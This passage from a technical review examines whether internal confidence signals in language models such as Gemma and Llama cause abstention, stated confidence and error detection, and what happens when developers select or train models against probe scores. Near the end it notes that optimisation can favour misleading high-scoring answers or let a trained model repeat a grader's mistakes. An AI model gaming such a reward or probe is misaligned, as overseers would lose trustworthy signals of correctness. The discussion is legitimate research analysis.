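Those shares aren't parts of a whole, even though they add up to more than 93%. On the regression's scale, the total effect was −0.82. The two routes contributed −0.55 and −0.22, and a direct effect of −0.32 remained, which is 39% of the total. These three effects add up to −1.09. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a logistic model doesn't split neatly into parts, so the percentages indicate little more than which route was larger.

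### The abstain option inside the measurement

The 67.1% has a more serious problem. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever $C_{abstain}$ was larger than every $C_i$, meaning that the margin was negative. The steered margin is the original margin plus $M_1$. Since these two numbers determine whether Gemma abstains, $M_1$ is more part of how the choice is defined than a cause of it.

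Suppose a vector has nothing to do with knowledge and only makes the digit "5", which stands for abstaining, more likely. Gemma's averages without steering were 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining, a margin of 0.12. If the vector raises abstaining to 0.40 and shrinks everything else in proportion, the best answer falls to 0.30. Then

$$M_1 = (0.30 - 0.37) - (0.40 - 0.25) = -0.22$$

The margin drops to −0.10 and Gemma abstains. In the mediation analysis, this would count as a shift in confidence. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, which raised the share to 71.0% but didn't solve this problem. They also report that changes in the best answer's probability and the abstain option's probability correlated at −0.89. Some negative correlation is unavoidable because the five probabilities add up to 1.

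The steering vector has the same ambiguity. The 25 high-margin questions had an average confidence of 0.64 in the answer and 0.12 in abstaining, while the low-margin ones had 0.29 and 0.27. The vector could carry the difference in answer confidence, the difference in abstention confidence, or both. Kumaran and colleagues built it this way on purpose, since a steering vector should come from the setting in which it will be used. But this means the intervention may have changed the model's choice directly instead of changing the confidence behind it.

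The first two phases answer part of this objection. The abstain option couldn't have influenced confidence measured in the first phase, because it hadn't been introduced yet, and that confidence predicted abstention in all four models. This is only a correlation, though, because no phase combined an intervention with a confidence measurement free of the option's influence.

The fourth phase changed the decision rule. The prompt told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that likelihood exceeded a threshold $T$, which ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which answering and abstaining were equally likely was approximately

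$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

with $C$ in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's even point was a threshold of 46%, and at 60% it was about 10%, so it was far too cautious. But it did combine the two quantities. Adding first-phase confidence to a regression that already had the threshold raised the fit from 0.105 to 0.241, so when the threshold rose, GPT-4o didn't just decline more questions at random.

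In this phase, Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold but only measured confidence. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, the threshold had no detectable effect on Gemma, the model used for steering. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, both confidence and the threshold affected abstention.

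A result from the fourth phase strengthens the objection to the third. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced first-phase confidence with GPT-4o's confidence under the threshold instruction, this later measure correlated with abstention at −0.91, while the threshold itself correlated with abstention at only 0.11. They concluded that the later measure already reflected the decision whether to abstain. The third phase's vector and mediator also come from prompts that offered the abstain option, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

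Activations from the first phase may help answer this objection. In Gemma, the activation just before the answer predicted which questions the model would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence and verbal confidence (AUROC 0.77). The activation therefore contained information relevant to abstention before the model had the option to abstain. Neither confidence measure captured this information, nor did question difficulty or wording, so it may not be confidence at all. A next experiment could build the steering vector from first-phase activations and apply it in the second phase. If that vector changed abstention by a similar amount, it would answer most of the objection.

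In a separate prompt, each model rated its confidence in its first-phase answer on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These verbal ratings predicted correctness less well than token confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, and for Gemma and Qwen they predicted abstention slightly better than token confidence did. Abstention seems to track something that predicts correctness poorly.

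Together, the four phases make it likely that these models use some form of confidence when deciding whether to answer. The steering result alone supports the narrower claim that Gemma has a direction that controls whether it abstains.

### A direction for unanswerable questions

A model can also have reason to abstain when a text doesn't contain the answer. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B a passage and a question, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage was insufficient. They computed the difference in mean activations between unanswerable and answerable questions at many layers and tokens. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable", when added to the model's activations.

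Adding this direction at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged over four datasets. Subtracting it lowered the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence, as Lavi and colleagues argue, that the direction influences the decision to abstain. But they had selected the direction for its effect on the word the models use to abstain, so it is not surprising that adding it produces that word. A direction that only made the models write *unanswerable* would have the same effect on both kinds of question.

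The direction's performance as a detector is better evidence that it carries information about the passage. On RepLiQA, a dataset of newly written documents that models can't have memorised, Llama abstained on 41.9% of the unanswerable questions when told to do so. The direction flagged 96.1% of them, with few false alarms. It therefore detected many unanswerable questions that the model went on to answer, which a direction that only predicted the model's reply would have missed.

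The signal also transferred between datasets, although it often needed a new threshold. With its original threshold, a direction from MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, detected 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD. With a new threshold, it detected 78.1%. The directions worked less well on questions with false assumptions, where the F1 score was about 60% even with new thresholds. The signal may therefore be specific to missing information, and a low value doesn't mean that the model is confident in its own knowledge.

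### Where stated confidence comes from

A cleaner way to separate confidence from the decision it informs is to intervene before the prompt specifies that decision. Kumaran and colleagues did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, whose patching results appeared in the previous section, to test whether a model computes its confidence when asked for it or has already done so by the time it finishes reading the answer.

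Their prompt shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, then instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes. It ends with a colon, and the model then states its rating. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the line break can't reflect the instructions that follow. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant there in advance. The objection to the abstention experiment is much weaker here, because the model can't be preparing to write "Almost certain" before it has read the instructions.

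Kumaran and colleagues compared several positions in Gemma 3 27B:

| Position | Can a probe read the stated confidence? | Do interventions there change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | Weakly | No |
| Line break after the answer | Yes | Yes, most strongly at layers 21–26 |
| Next token | Yes | No |
| A colon within the rating instructions | Yes | No |
| Final colon, before the rating | Yes, but at later layers | Yes, mostly from layer 30 |

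The steering vectors came from 50 correct answers, 25 rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". Steering at the line break moved the ratings up or down, and replacing the activation there with an average partly disrupted them. Swapping in the activation from another answer moved the ratings towards that answer's confidence, in both directions, by more than general disruption could explain. An alternative explanation would have to account for these three results and the partial recovery from patching.

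A probe on the token after the line break could predict both the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct, but steering, patching and ablation at that token left the rating unchanged. A researcher who relied on the probe alone to find where the model produces its rating would have picked the wrong token.

Steering at the colon before the answer also had no effect on stated confidence in this study. In the abstention study, steering worked at the same kind of position, the last token before the model chose an option. This difference makes sense if a model decides whether to answer before it writes anything and rates an answer only after reading it. But it also means that the two studies probably didn't manipulate the same signal, which makes their results harder to combine.

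#### Following the information

To trace how confidence travels between tokens, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens, so that one could not take information from the other. They used a short prompt in which the model rates its confidence with a digit from 0 to 9, and counted how often the rating changed. Blocking the final colon from the question or answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. Blocking it from the line break changed up to 21%, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers, 22 to 28. This order suggests that confidence information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

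In the original, longer prompt, preventing the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect. The information could still reach the colon through the prompt's more than one hundred tokens of instructions. Preventing every later token from attending to the line break changed 20% of ratings.

The longer prompt also gives a rough idea of how much information passes through the line break. When no later token could read any of the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When only the line break could read it, 40% still changed. The pathway through the line break therefore preserved some ratings, but many depended on information that took another pathway. Kumaran and colleagues call storage at the line break the dominant pathway, though not the only one, but "one important pathway" would fit these figures better.

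The experiments show that Gemma stores information about its confidence before it reads any request for a rating. They don't fully support the paper's slightly stronger claim that the model computes confidence automatically while it generates an answer. The prompt opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which could itself lead the model to assess that answer.

#### More than token probabilities

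Kumaran and colleagues tested whether verbal confidence is simply a report of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. They summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

These summaries therefore leave out most of what determines the rating. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the activations contain an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but the 38% doesn't show it, because an activation in Gemma has 5,376 numbers, which can also represent the question's topic and difficulty. A model may well state lower confidence about obscure topics whatever its answer is.

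The 38% was also measured at layer 40, which may be too late in the model. Interventions at the line break worked best at layers 21 to 26, and most of the information had reached the final colon by layer 36. By layer 40, the line break may have become another position where confidence can be decoded but has no effect on the output. The share explained at the layers where interventions work would be a better guide to what the model uses.

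### Detecting and correcting errors

If the stored signal is a general assessment of the answer, it should affect more than a confidence rating. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, then saw each answer again and replied Y or N when asked whether it was correct. It could then give a new answer.

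Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues measure its ability to tell them apart with

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers endorsed}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers endorsed})$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. With these rounded shares it is 2.05 − 0.47 = 1.58, and the exact ones give 1.67. The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

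The causal tests used 1,000 questions, on which $d'$ was 1.17. Corrupting the answer reduced it to 0.09. Restoring the line break's original activation at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of about 74%. Ablation gave a very different picture:

| Position | Error detection recovered by restoring it | Effect of ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | About 100%, at layer 15 | Severe loss in early and middle layers |
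| Line break after the answer | About 74%, at layer 30 | None |
| Next token | None | None |
| Last token of the prompt | About 107%, at layer 35 | Complete loss in late layers |

The line break is therefore sufficient to restore most of the ability but isn't necessary for it. It seems to be a backup route that matters when the other route is damaged. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token alone left a $d'$ of 0.82, and ablating the line break as well reduced it to 0.31. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. As with stated confidence, probes could predict the verdict from tokens after the line break, but restoring those tokens had no effect.

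A probe on Gemma's activation at the line break, which comes before the request for a verdict, predicted whether the model would give Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986. On wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958, while stated confidence and token probabilities together reached 0.715. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at 0.46 with whether the answer was right, so the activation tracks the model's later judgement of its answer more closely than it tracks correctness.

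The evidence about correcting errors is weaker. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which new answers were right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's stated confidence, token probabilities and verdict together did no better than chance. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for the other three signals together.

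When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers written by another model, the AUROC for successful correction rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. This is an easier problem because Gemma had already answered most of these questions correctly, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether Gemma knew the answer. To rule out this kind of explanation, they added to their baseline an estimate of how reliably Gemma could answer each question, and the probe still improved on it. But that baseline already had an AUROC of 0.915, so this check is very unlikely to have been limited to the 856 difficult cases.

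The patching and ablation experiments measured only whether Gemma detected an error, so they provide causal evidence only about detection. The evidence on successful correction is a modest correlation.

### Recall and uncertainty in the same circuits

Confidence may be hard to manipulate separately from knowledge. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Teplica and colleagues (NAACL 2025) found that the same model components contributed to both accurate answers and the uncertainty estimates that P(IK) probes read from the model.

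This fits a simple account in which the model's success at recalling a fact affects both its answer and its uncertainty. It also makes ablation results harder to interpret. If removing a component makes a model abstain more often, the component may have carried the model's confidence, or the model may have lost the fact, in which case abstaining was correct. Grading the model's answers after the ablation would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stays the same while abstention rises, a change in confidence is the better explanation.

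Shared components are compatible with the evidence for a separate assessment after the answer. P(IK) probes estimate whether the model can answer the question at all, which could depend on recall. The signal at the line break comes after a particular answer, so it could also reflect a check of that answer.

### How far the results reach

Nearly all of these experiments used short factual answers. On SimpleQA the answer was a single digit, and on TriviaQA, where the models were explicitly told not to reason, it was usually a few tokens. The interventions used open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Kumaran and colleagues studied GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B only through their outputs, so the evidence that those larger models use confidence is behavioural.

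The verbal-confidence results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on maths problems and MMLU. The error-detection study repeated its probing, but not its main patching experiment, on a task where Gemma had to say whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the work comes from an overlapping group of researchers at Google DeepMind and relies on Gemma 3 27B, so it would be useful for other groups to run the same interventions on other models.

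These findings are hardest to extend to longer answers. In Magistral, the only reasoning model in these studies, probes could predict stated confidence from the written reasoning, and did so better towards its end. The last token of the reasoning was about as informative as the line break after the answer. But a report with dozens of claims has no single token that follows "the answer", and a model might be sure of some claims and unsure of others, so it would be much harder to find one place to patch or steer.

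## Whether a causal signal is a better guide to truth

A confidence signal can relate to a model's behaviour in three ways, and it can be accurate or inaccurate in each. It can be part of the computation that produces the answer. It can be an evaluation that the model uses to decide whether to abstain or how much confidence to state. Or it can be a bystander that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

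When Davide and Collovà removed a false word's direction from Minerva's activations, some wrong answers became right. The false word may well have helped produce those wrong answers, which would make it a cause but a bad guide to truth. In one of the tasks below, however, a variable in the computation predicts right answers almost perfectly.

Evaluations also vary in accuracy. Gemma's yes-or-no judgements of its own TriviaQA answers were fairly accurate, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.88 if the underlying scores follow normal curves. The evaluation behind its abstentions looks much less accurate. Kumaran and colleagues found that the activation they used to predict abstention ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token confidence. Any information about correctness that this activation held beyond token and verbal confidence predicted abstention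 no better than chance (0.51).

Some signals predict whether an answer is correct without influencing it. The clearest example is another model's activations, which Ashuach and colleagues found predict correctness nearly as well as the answering model's own. Other signals neither influence the answer nor predict its correctness, which is true of almost any random direction in the model's activations.

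### The argument from causality to robustness

Even so, there is a reasonable argument, based on an older idea in machine learning, that causal signals should survive distribution shift better than others. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) assumes that causal relations stay fixed between domains while spurious ones vary. For example, a reviewer's opinion shapes the words of a review whether the product is a book or a film, but the share of books in the data can change. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes methods that look for causal predictors for this reason, and warns that one of the best known, invariant risk minimisation, can still use non-causal features.

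The idea doesn't carry over directly to confidence signals. In the review example, the stable relation involves the reviewer's opinion, which is what the classifier has to predict. A causal confidence signal has a stable relation to the model's answer, but a gate has to predict whether that answer is correct. If a country moves its capital, a model trained before the move will recall the old one by the same mechanism as before, and nothing in that mechanism will indicate the error.

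Huang and colleagues give a version for language models in two steps: success suggests a systematic mechanism, and the same mechanism on a new question suggests a right answer. Using this to rank answers takes four premises:

1. A model that reliably answers one kind of question does so by a systematic mechanism.
2. If that mechanism runs on a new question, the answer is probably right.
3. If it doesn't run, the answer is probably wrong.
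4. Causal tests on familiar questions can find the mechanism and show whether it runs on new ones.

### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang and colleagues tested the argument mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of a mechanism.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable in the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Given two names, one of them repeated, give the other | Whether the answer is the first or second name |
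| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | The result of checking each limit |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | The position of the chosen option |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse |

In the last task, a reply counts as correct if the model pretends not to know a book it can identify, so success on that task does not measure truth.

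Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the variable properly. Suppose a new question says that Mary and John were working at the school and John decided to give a book to someone. The model answers "Mary", the first name. The method then works like this:

1. Using questions the model has answered correctly, distributed alignment search finds the part of the activations that carries "first" or "second".
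2. The researchers run the new question and save that part.
3. They copy it into a familiar question, say one about Tom and Anna where the right answer is Anna, and leave everything else alone.
4. If the saved part really carries "first", the model should now answer "Tom".
5. They repeat this with $k$ familiar questions and count how often the answer comes out as predicted.

The confidence score is the share of successes:

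$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{predicted answer}_i]$$

Nine successes out of ten give a score of 0.9. If the model had output "Mary" for some other reason, perhaps a bias towards common names, the copied part would not clearly encode a position and the score should be lower. When a mechanism has several variables, the researchers check them one at a time. Another version of the score uses the probabilities of the predicted tokens instead of counting answers.

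Value probing skips the copying and takes much less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to tell the variable's values apart, again on correctly answered questions, and use its highest probability as the score. If the classifier gives "first" 0.95 and "second" 0.05, the score is 0.95. But a wrong answer can also score high, for example if the activation for Geneva lies well within those for French cities. That may be why value probing did so badly on RAVEL, with an AUROC of 0.603 even on familiar prompts.

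Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when a model rarely makes mistakes. On familiar prompts, though, counterfactual simulation did not consistently beat the other methods. It did best on IOI (0.999) and RAVEL (0.924), but an ordinary correctness probe on the last prompt token did better on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919), and token confidence did better on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785).

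The picture changed when Huang and colleagues altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the solution, picking alterations that made the model less accurate. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations, and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Here are six of the ten, with the most favourable of four token-confidence scores in each row:

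| Alteration | Token confidence | Probe, last prompt token | Probe, location of the variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| IOI: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL: both examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: extra option saying the answer is A | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
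| UnlearnHP: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation seems to help more when the altered prompt reduces the model's accuracy more. In the Suriname prompts, the model sees two worked examples, both about Surinamese cities, before a question about a city in another country. Huang and colleagues ran the same test with seven countries. With Vietnam, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best token-confidence score was about the same as counterfactual simulation's (0.933 and 0.932). With Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and token confidence to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

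The two probe columns are a cleaner test of whether causal features are more robust, because the probes differ only in location. On PriceTag, IOI and RAVEL, the probe at the variable's location did better under all six alterations, by 0.11 on average. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the variable is at the last prompt token, so this comparison isn't possible. However, on reworded IOI questions, a probe on activations outside the mechanism scored higher (0.749) than the probe on the variable (0.665).

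The method is limited because someone must know the mechanism, or a useful part of it, before predicting any errors. Anyone who knows exactly how to solve PriceTag can write a line of code that gives the right answer, so they don't need a confidence signal. On MMLU, the known mechanism covers only how the model turns a chosen position into an answer, not how it decides which option is true. RAVEL is probably the most promising case, because the researchers know how the task works without having to supply the facts. Huang and colleagues hope that automated tools will propose mechanisms for other tasks.

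### Which premises hold

A model's reliable success doesn't show which mechanism it uses. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either nested properly or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting, which is another case of aliasing. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but don't nest properly, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule.

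A third group of models judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it misclassifies half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and suppress it on familiar input. If so, a causal test on familiar input could find the mechanism the models use there but miss the one they use on new strings.

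Whether a running mechanism gives a right answer depends on the task. Correctly comparing a price with two limits gives the right answer in any currency, but a recall mechanism can run perfectly and return a false fact. Huang and colleagues' experiments couldn't do much to test the premise that a running mechanism gives a right answer, because they chose alterations that leave the correct procedure unchanged. So their results support causal signals for new currencies and distracting examples, but provide little evidence about new facts.

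It is safer to infer the converse, that an answer is probably wrong if the mechanism doesn't run, but this isn't certain. The model may reach the right answer through another mechanism, and guessing will be right a quarter of the time on a four-option question.

The premise that a causal signal is a better guide to truth causes the most trouble when a developer chooses a location in the model using only patching results. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer activations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its final answer is right.

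Suppose an answer needs two steps, and the model gets the first right 99% of the time and the second 70%. A signal that perfectly records whether the first step is right is a cause of every right answer. But it is low for only 3% of wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.52.

A location's causal role can also change with the input. In Li and colleagues' bracket models, ablating an attention head had effects on familiar strings that correlated only weakly with its effects on new ones.

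Non-causal signals do not always fail either. Some of the bracket models had attention heads that tracked the nesting of familiar strings, and those models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Yet when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some kinds had made the models less likely to follow that rule. In another 79 small models, which turned statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted behaviour on new sentences, but ablation did not change that behaviour. However, these patterns predict which rule a model will follow, while a gate needs a signal that predicts which of a single model's answers are right.

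Ying and colleagues found a similar difference between reading and steering. Their general truth direction detected truth in all their domains, but steering Llama 8B with it reduced the model's preference for right answers on 1,024 factual questions by 0.07 in log-probability. Directions specific to one domain increased that preference by 0.05 on average. Both effects are small, changing the odds by 5–7%. The general direction was also based partly on examples of sycophancy, which may explain the result, since steering with the sycophancy direction alone reduced the preference even more.

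### Accuracy and stated confidence

The signal a model uses to state its confidence can differ from the signal that tracks its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model got each question right over 50 attempts, and separately asked it to rate its confidence without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, one linear probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

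That number alone is weak evidence, because perpendicular probes can still rank examples almost identically. The prompts also differed, and Poulis and colleagues found that different prompts can be enough to make directions nearly perpendicular.

Miao and Ungar's further tests are more convincing. In matched activations, they found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then removed one set at a time. A probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and a probe for accuracy kept 72–96% without the confidence directions. The most closely related combinations of the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40, so the signals overlap somewhat, but most of the information is separate.

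They then steered the models with a confidence vector. This moved Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems from 64.7% down to 23.1% or up to 99.0%, so the direction influences what the model states. Miao and Ungar built such vectors by comparing activations for the same question under instructions to be more or less confident. Because the question stays the same, the comparison leaves out most of what makes one question harder for the model than another. Steering changes the stated confidence but may not change the assessment behind it.

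They ran no matching intervention on the accuracy direction, so nobody has established whether it is part of the computation that produces the answer or only correlates with the answer's accuracy.

They also compared difference-of-means directions for accuracy and confidence. The cosine between them was as high as +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. This reversal must come from the model reading the instructions or preparing to follow them, rather than from "reasoning contamination", as they call it, because they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating first.

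Miao and Ungar also combined the two signals, using a probe to estimate the model's chance of success and steering to push its stated confidence towards that estimate. On maths problems, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. This could help a person who reads the stated confidence, but a gate could use the probe's estimate directly, since all the information about accuracy comes from the probe.

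### Detecting a wrong number

A probe can also be very accurate at detecting something that doesn't predict the answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Linear probes detected the corrupted problems with AUROCs above 0.98, and at least 0.916 on kinds of error left out of their training, such as a result that was one too high. But among the corrupted problems, the same probes couldn't predict which errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

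Goel and colleagues then had the model redo the corrupted step whenever the probe fired. This reduced the share of corrupted problems on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise proportionally. They take this as evidence that the direction the probe reads isn't necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

This is weak evidence, because there was little accuracy to gain. The ordinary models got 23–31% of the uncorrupted problems right, and the inserted errors lowered that by 4 to 8 points, so even a perfect repair could have recovered little more than those points. On Qwen2.5-3B, redoing the step corrected 21 of 65 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong, a net gain of about 8 points. That is roughly all the accuracy lost to the corruption, but with so few problems the gain could also be chance.

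The low baseline accuracy also weakens the failure-prediction result. Each model had 258 runs, which works out to 86 for each of three conditions. At 29% accuracy, an inserted error could have turned a right answer into a wrong one on only about 25 problems.

Redoing a step also changes the text the model reads, so it can't isolate the signal's effect. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable, and they leave activation patching to later work.

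### When a correlate is enough

A developer might reply that a signal doesn't have to cause the model's behaviour to be useful to a gate outside the model. Doctors rely on thermometers even though thermometers don't cause fevers. The gate only needs a signal that correlates with correctness and continues to do so.

A bystander signal, which tracks the model's accuracy without causing its behaviour, remains a reliable guide to truth as long as whatever changes the accuracy also changes the signal. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and a bystander signal perfectly separates the two. If a gate uses this signal to release only answers to easy questions, 90% of the released answers are right. If the share of hard questions then rises from 50% to 80%, the gate releases 20% of answers instead of 50%, but 90% of those are still right.

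Now suppose an update to the model lowers its accuracy on easy questions to 60%. The signal still separates easy questions from hard ones, so the gate releases as many answers as before, but only 60% of them are right. A probe on a second model's activations would fail in the same way, because those activations don't change when a developer updates the first model.

Sometimes the signal changes but accuracy doesn't, as with Tran's frozen probe when users merely repeated a question. A probe that mostly follows the model's judgement of its own answers, as Lu's did, stops being a useful correlate of truth when the model endorses an error.

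If a developer has graded answers from the new conditions, they can measure directly how well the signal tracks truth there, and its causal role hardly matters. Without those answers, there is some reason to prefer a causal signal if the change leaves the method of solving the problem intact, as a new currency does, but much less if the facts have changed. Causal evidence matters most when the developer wants to correct the model's behaviour as well as filter its answers, since changing a signal that doesn't affect behaviour corrects nothing.

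When two locations have similar causal effects, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that better predicts correctness.

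## Optimising a model against its own confidence signal

A confidence signal that works well on a model's ordinary answers can become less reliable when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains the model with the score as a reward. Even training that doesn't use the signal can change the activations that a probe reads.

### Picking the highest-scored answer

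Suppose each answer has a score $S$ and a truth value $T$, which measures how accurate it is. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The highest of 32 independent scores averages about 2.07. For normal variables, the average truth value at a given score is

$$E[T \mid S = s] = 0.8\,s$$

so the chosen answer has an average truth value of 0.8 × 2.07 ≈ 1.66. A random answer would average 0, so selection helps a great deal. But the score overstates the truth value by about 0.41, because the highest score partly reflects a lucky error.

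This gain depends on the 32 answers being independent. If they are nearly identical, choosing among them gains little. The correlation of 0.8 also has to hold among answers to the same question, so a signal that tracks only how hard the question is would not help.

The weakest assumption is that truth keeps rising with the score at the highest scores, where a test set has few examples. Suppose that 1% of answers have a score of 4 but a truth value of −1. If any of these is among the candidates, it almost always has the highest score and is selected. With 32 candidates, the chance of having at least one is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or 27.5%. The selected answer's average truth value is 1.66 when there are none, so the overall average is about 0.725 × 1.66 − 0.275 = 0.93.

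| Answers to choose from | Average truth value, no misleading answers | Average truth value, 1% misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 1.66 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 2.26 | −0.75 |

More selection eventually makes the result worse than a random pick. An ordinary test might not reveal the problem, since the overall correlation is still about 0.70 and a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no misleading ones. Selection doesn't change the model, so misleading answers remain 1% of what it writes, but training can make them more common.

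### Rewarding a model with its own features

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes for both selection and training. They wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 5 million of Gemma's claims with web search, and counted the 23% it found unsupported as hallucinations.

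Of four probes trained on Gemma's activations, one finds claims in the text and another flags probable hallucinations. Gemma then receives each flagged claim again and maintains, corrects or retracts it. The other two probes estimate whether a correction or a retraction has dealt with the error.

Before any training, a single attempt by Gemma resolved 17% of the real hallucinations that the probes had flagged. Choosing from 32 attempts raised this to 31%, and choosing from 256 to 34%. The returns diminished, but showed no sign of the reversal in the table above. When Gemma instead rated its own attempts from 1 to 10, choosing from 256 reached only 22%. Both methods first took a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract, so the scores don't account for the whole gain.

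The researchers next used the two scoring probes in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. To earn a high reward, the text also had to be readable and specific. After 360 training steps, the model resolved 52% of the flagged hallucinations in single attempts. Scoring the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

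Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations overall when the system also chooses the best of 32 attempts. Their detailed results show where the reduction comes from:

| Stage | Hallucinations per response | Reduction, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model writing without help | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections and retractions inserted while it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
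| Counting errors those insertions resolve, minus true claims they spoil | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the first 10% is an improvement in the model's unaided writing. The trained model made almost as many claims per response as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from leaving claims out. The largest share of the total reduction comes from inserted corrections, which seem to make the model more careful in the rest of its answer. When the system recorded corrections without inserting them, the total reduction was 31%.

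The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, also achieved about 31%. Training and selection together therefore added about 27 percentage points. Gemini graded the final results with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels, so the trained model could have scored better by repeating Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand for this.

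### What a frozen reader prevents

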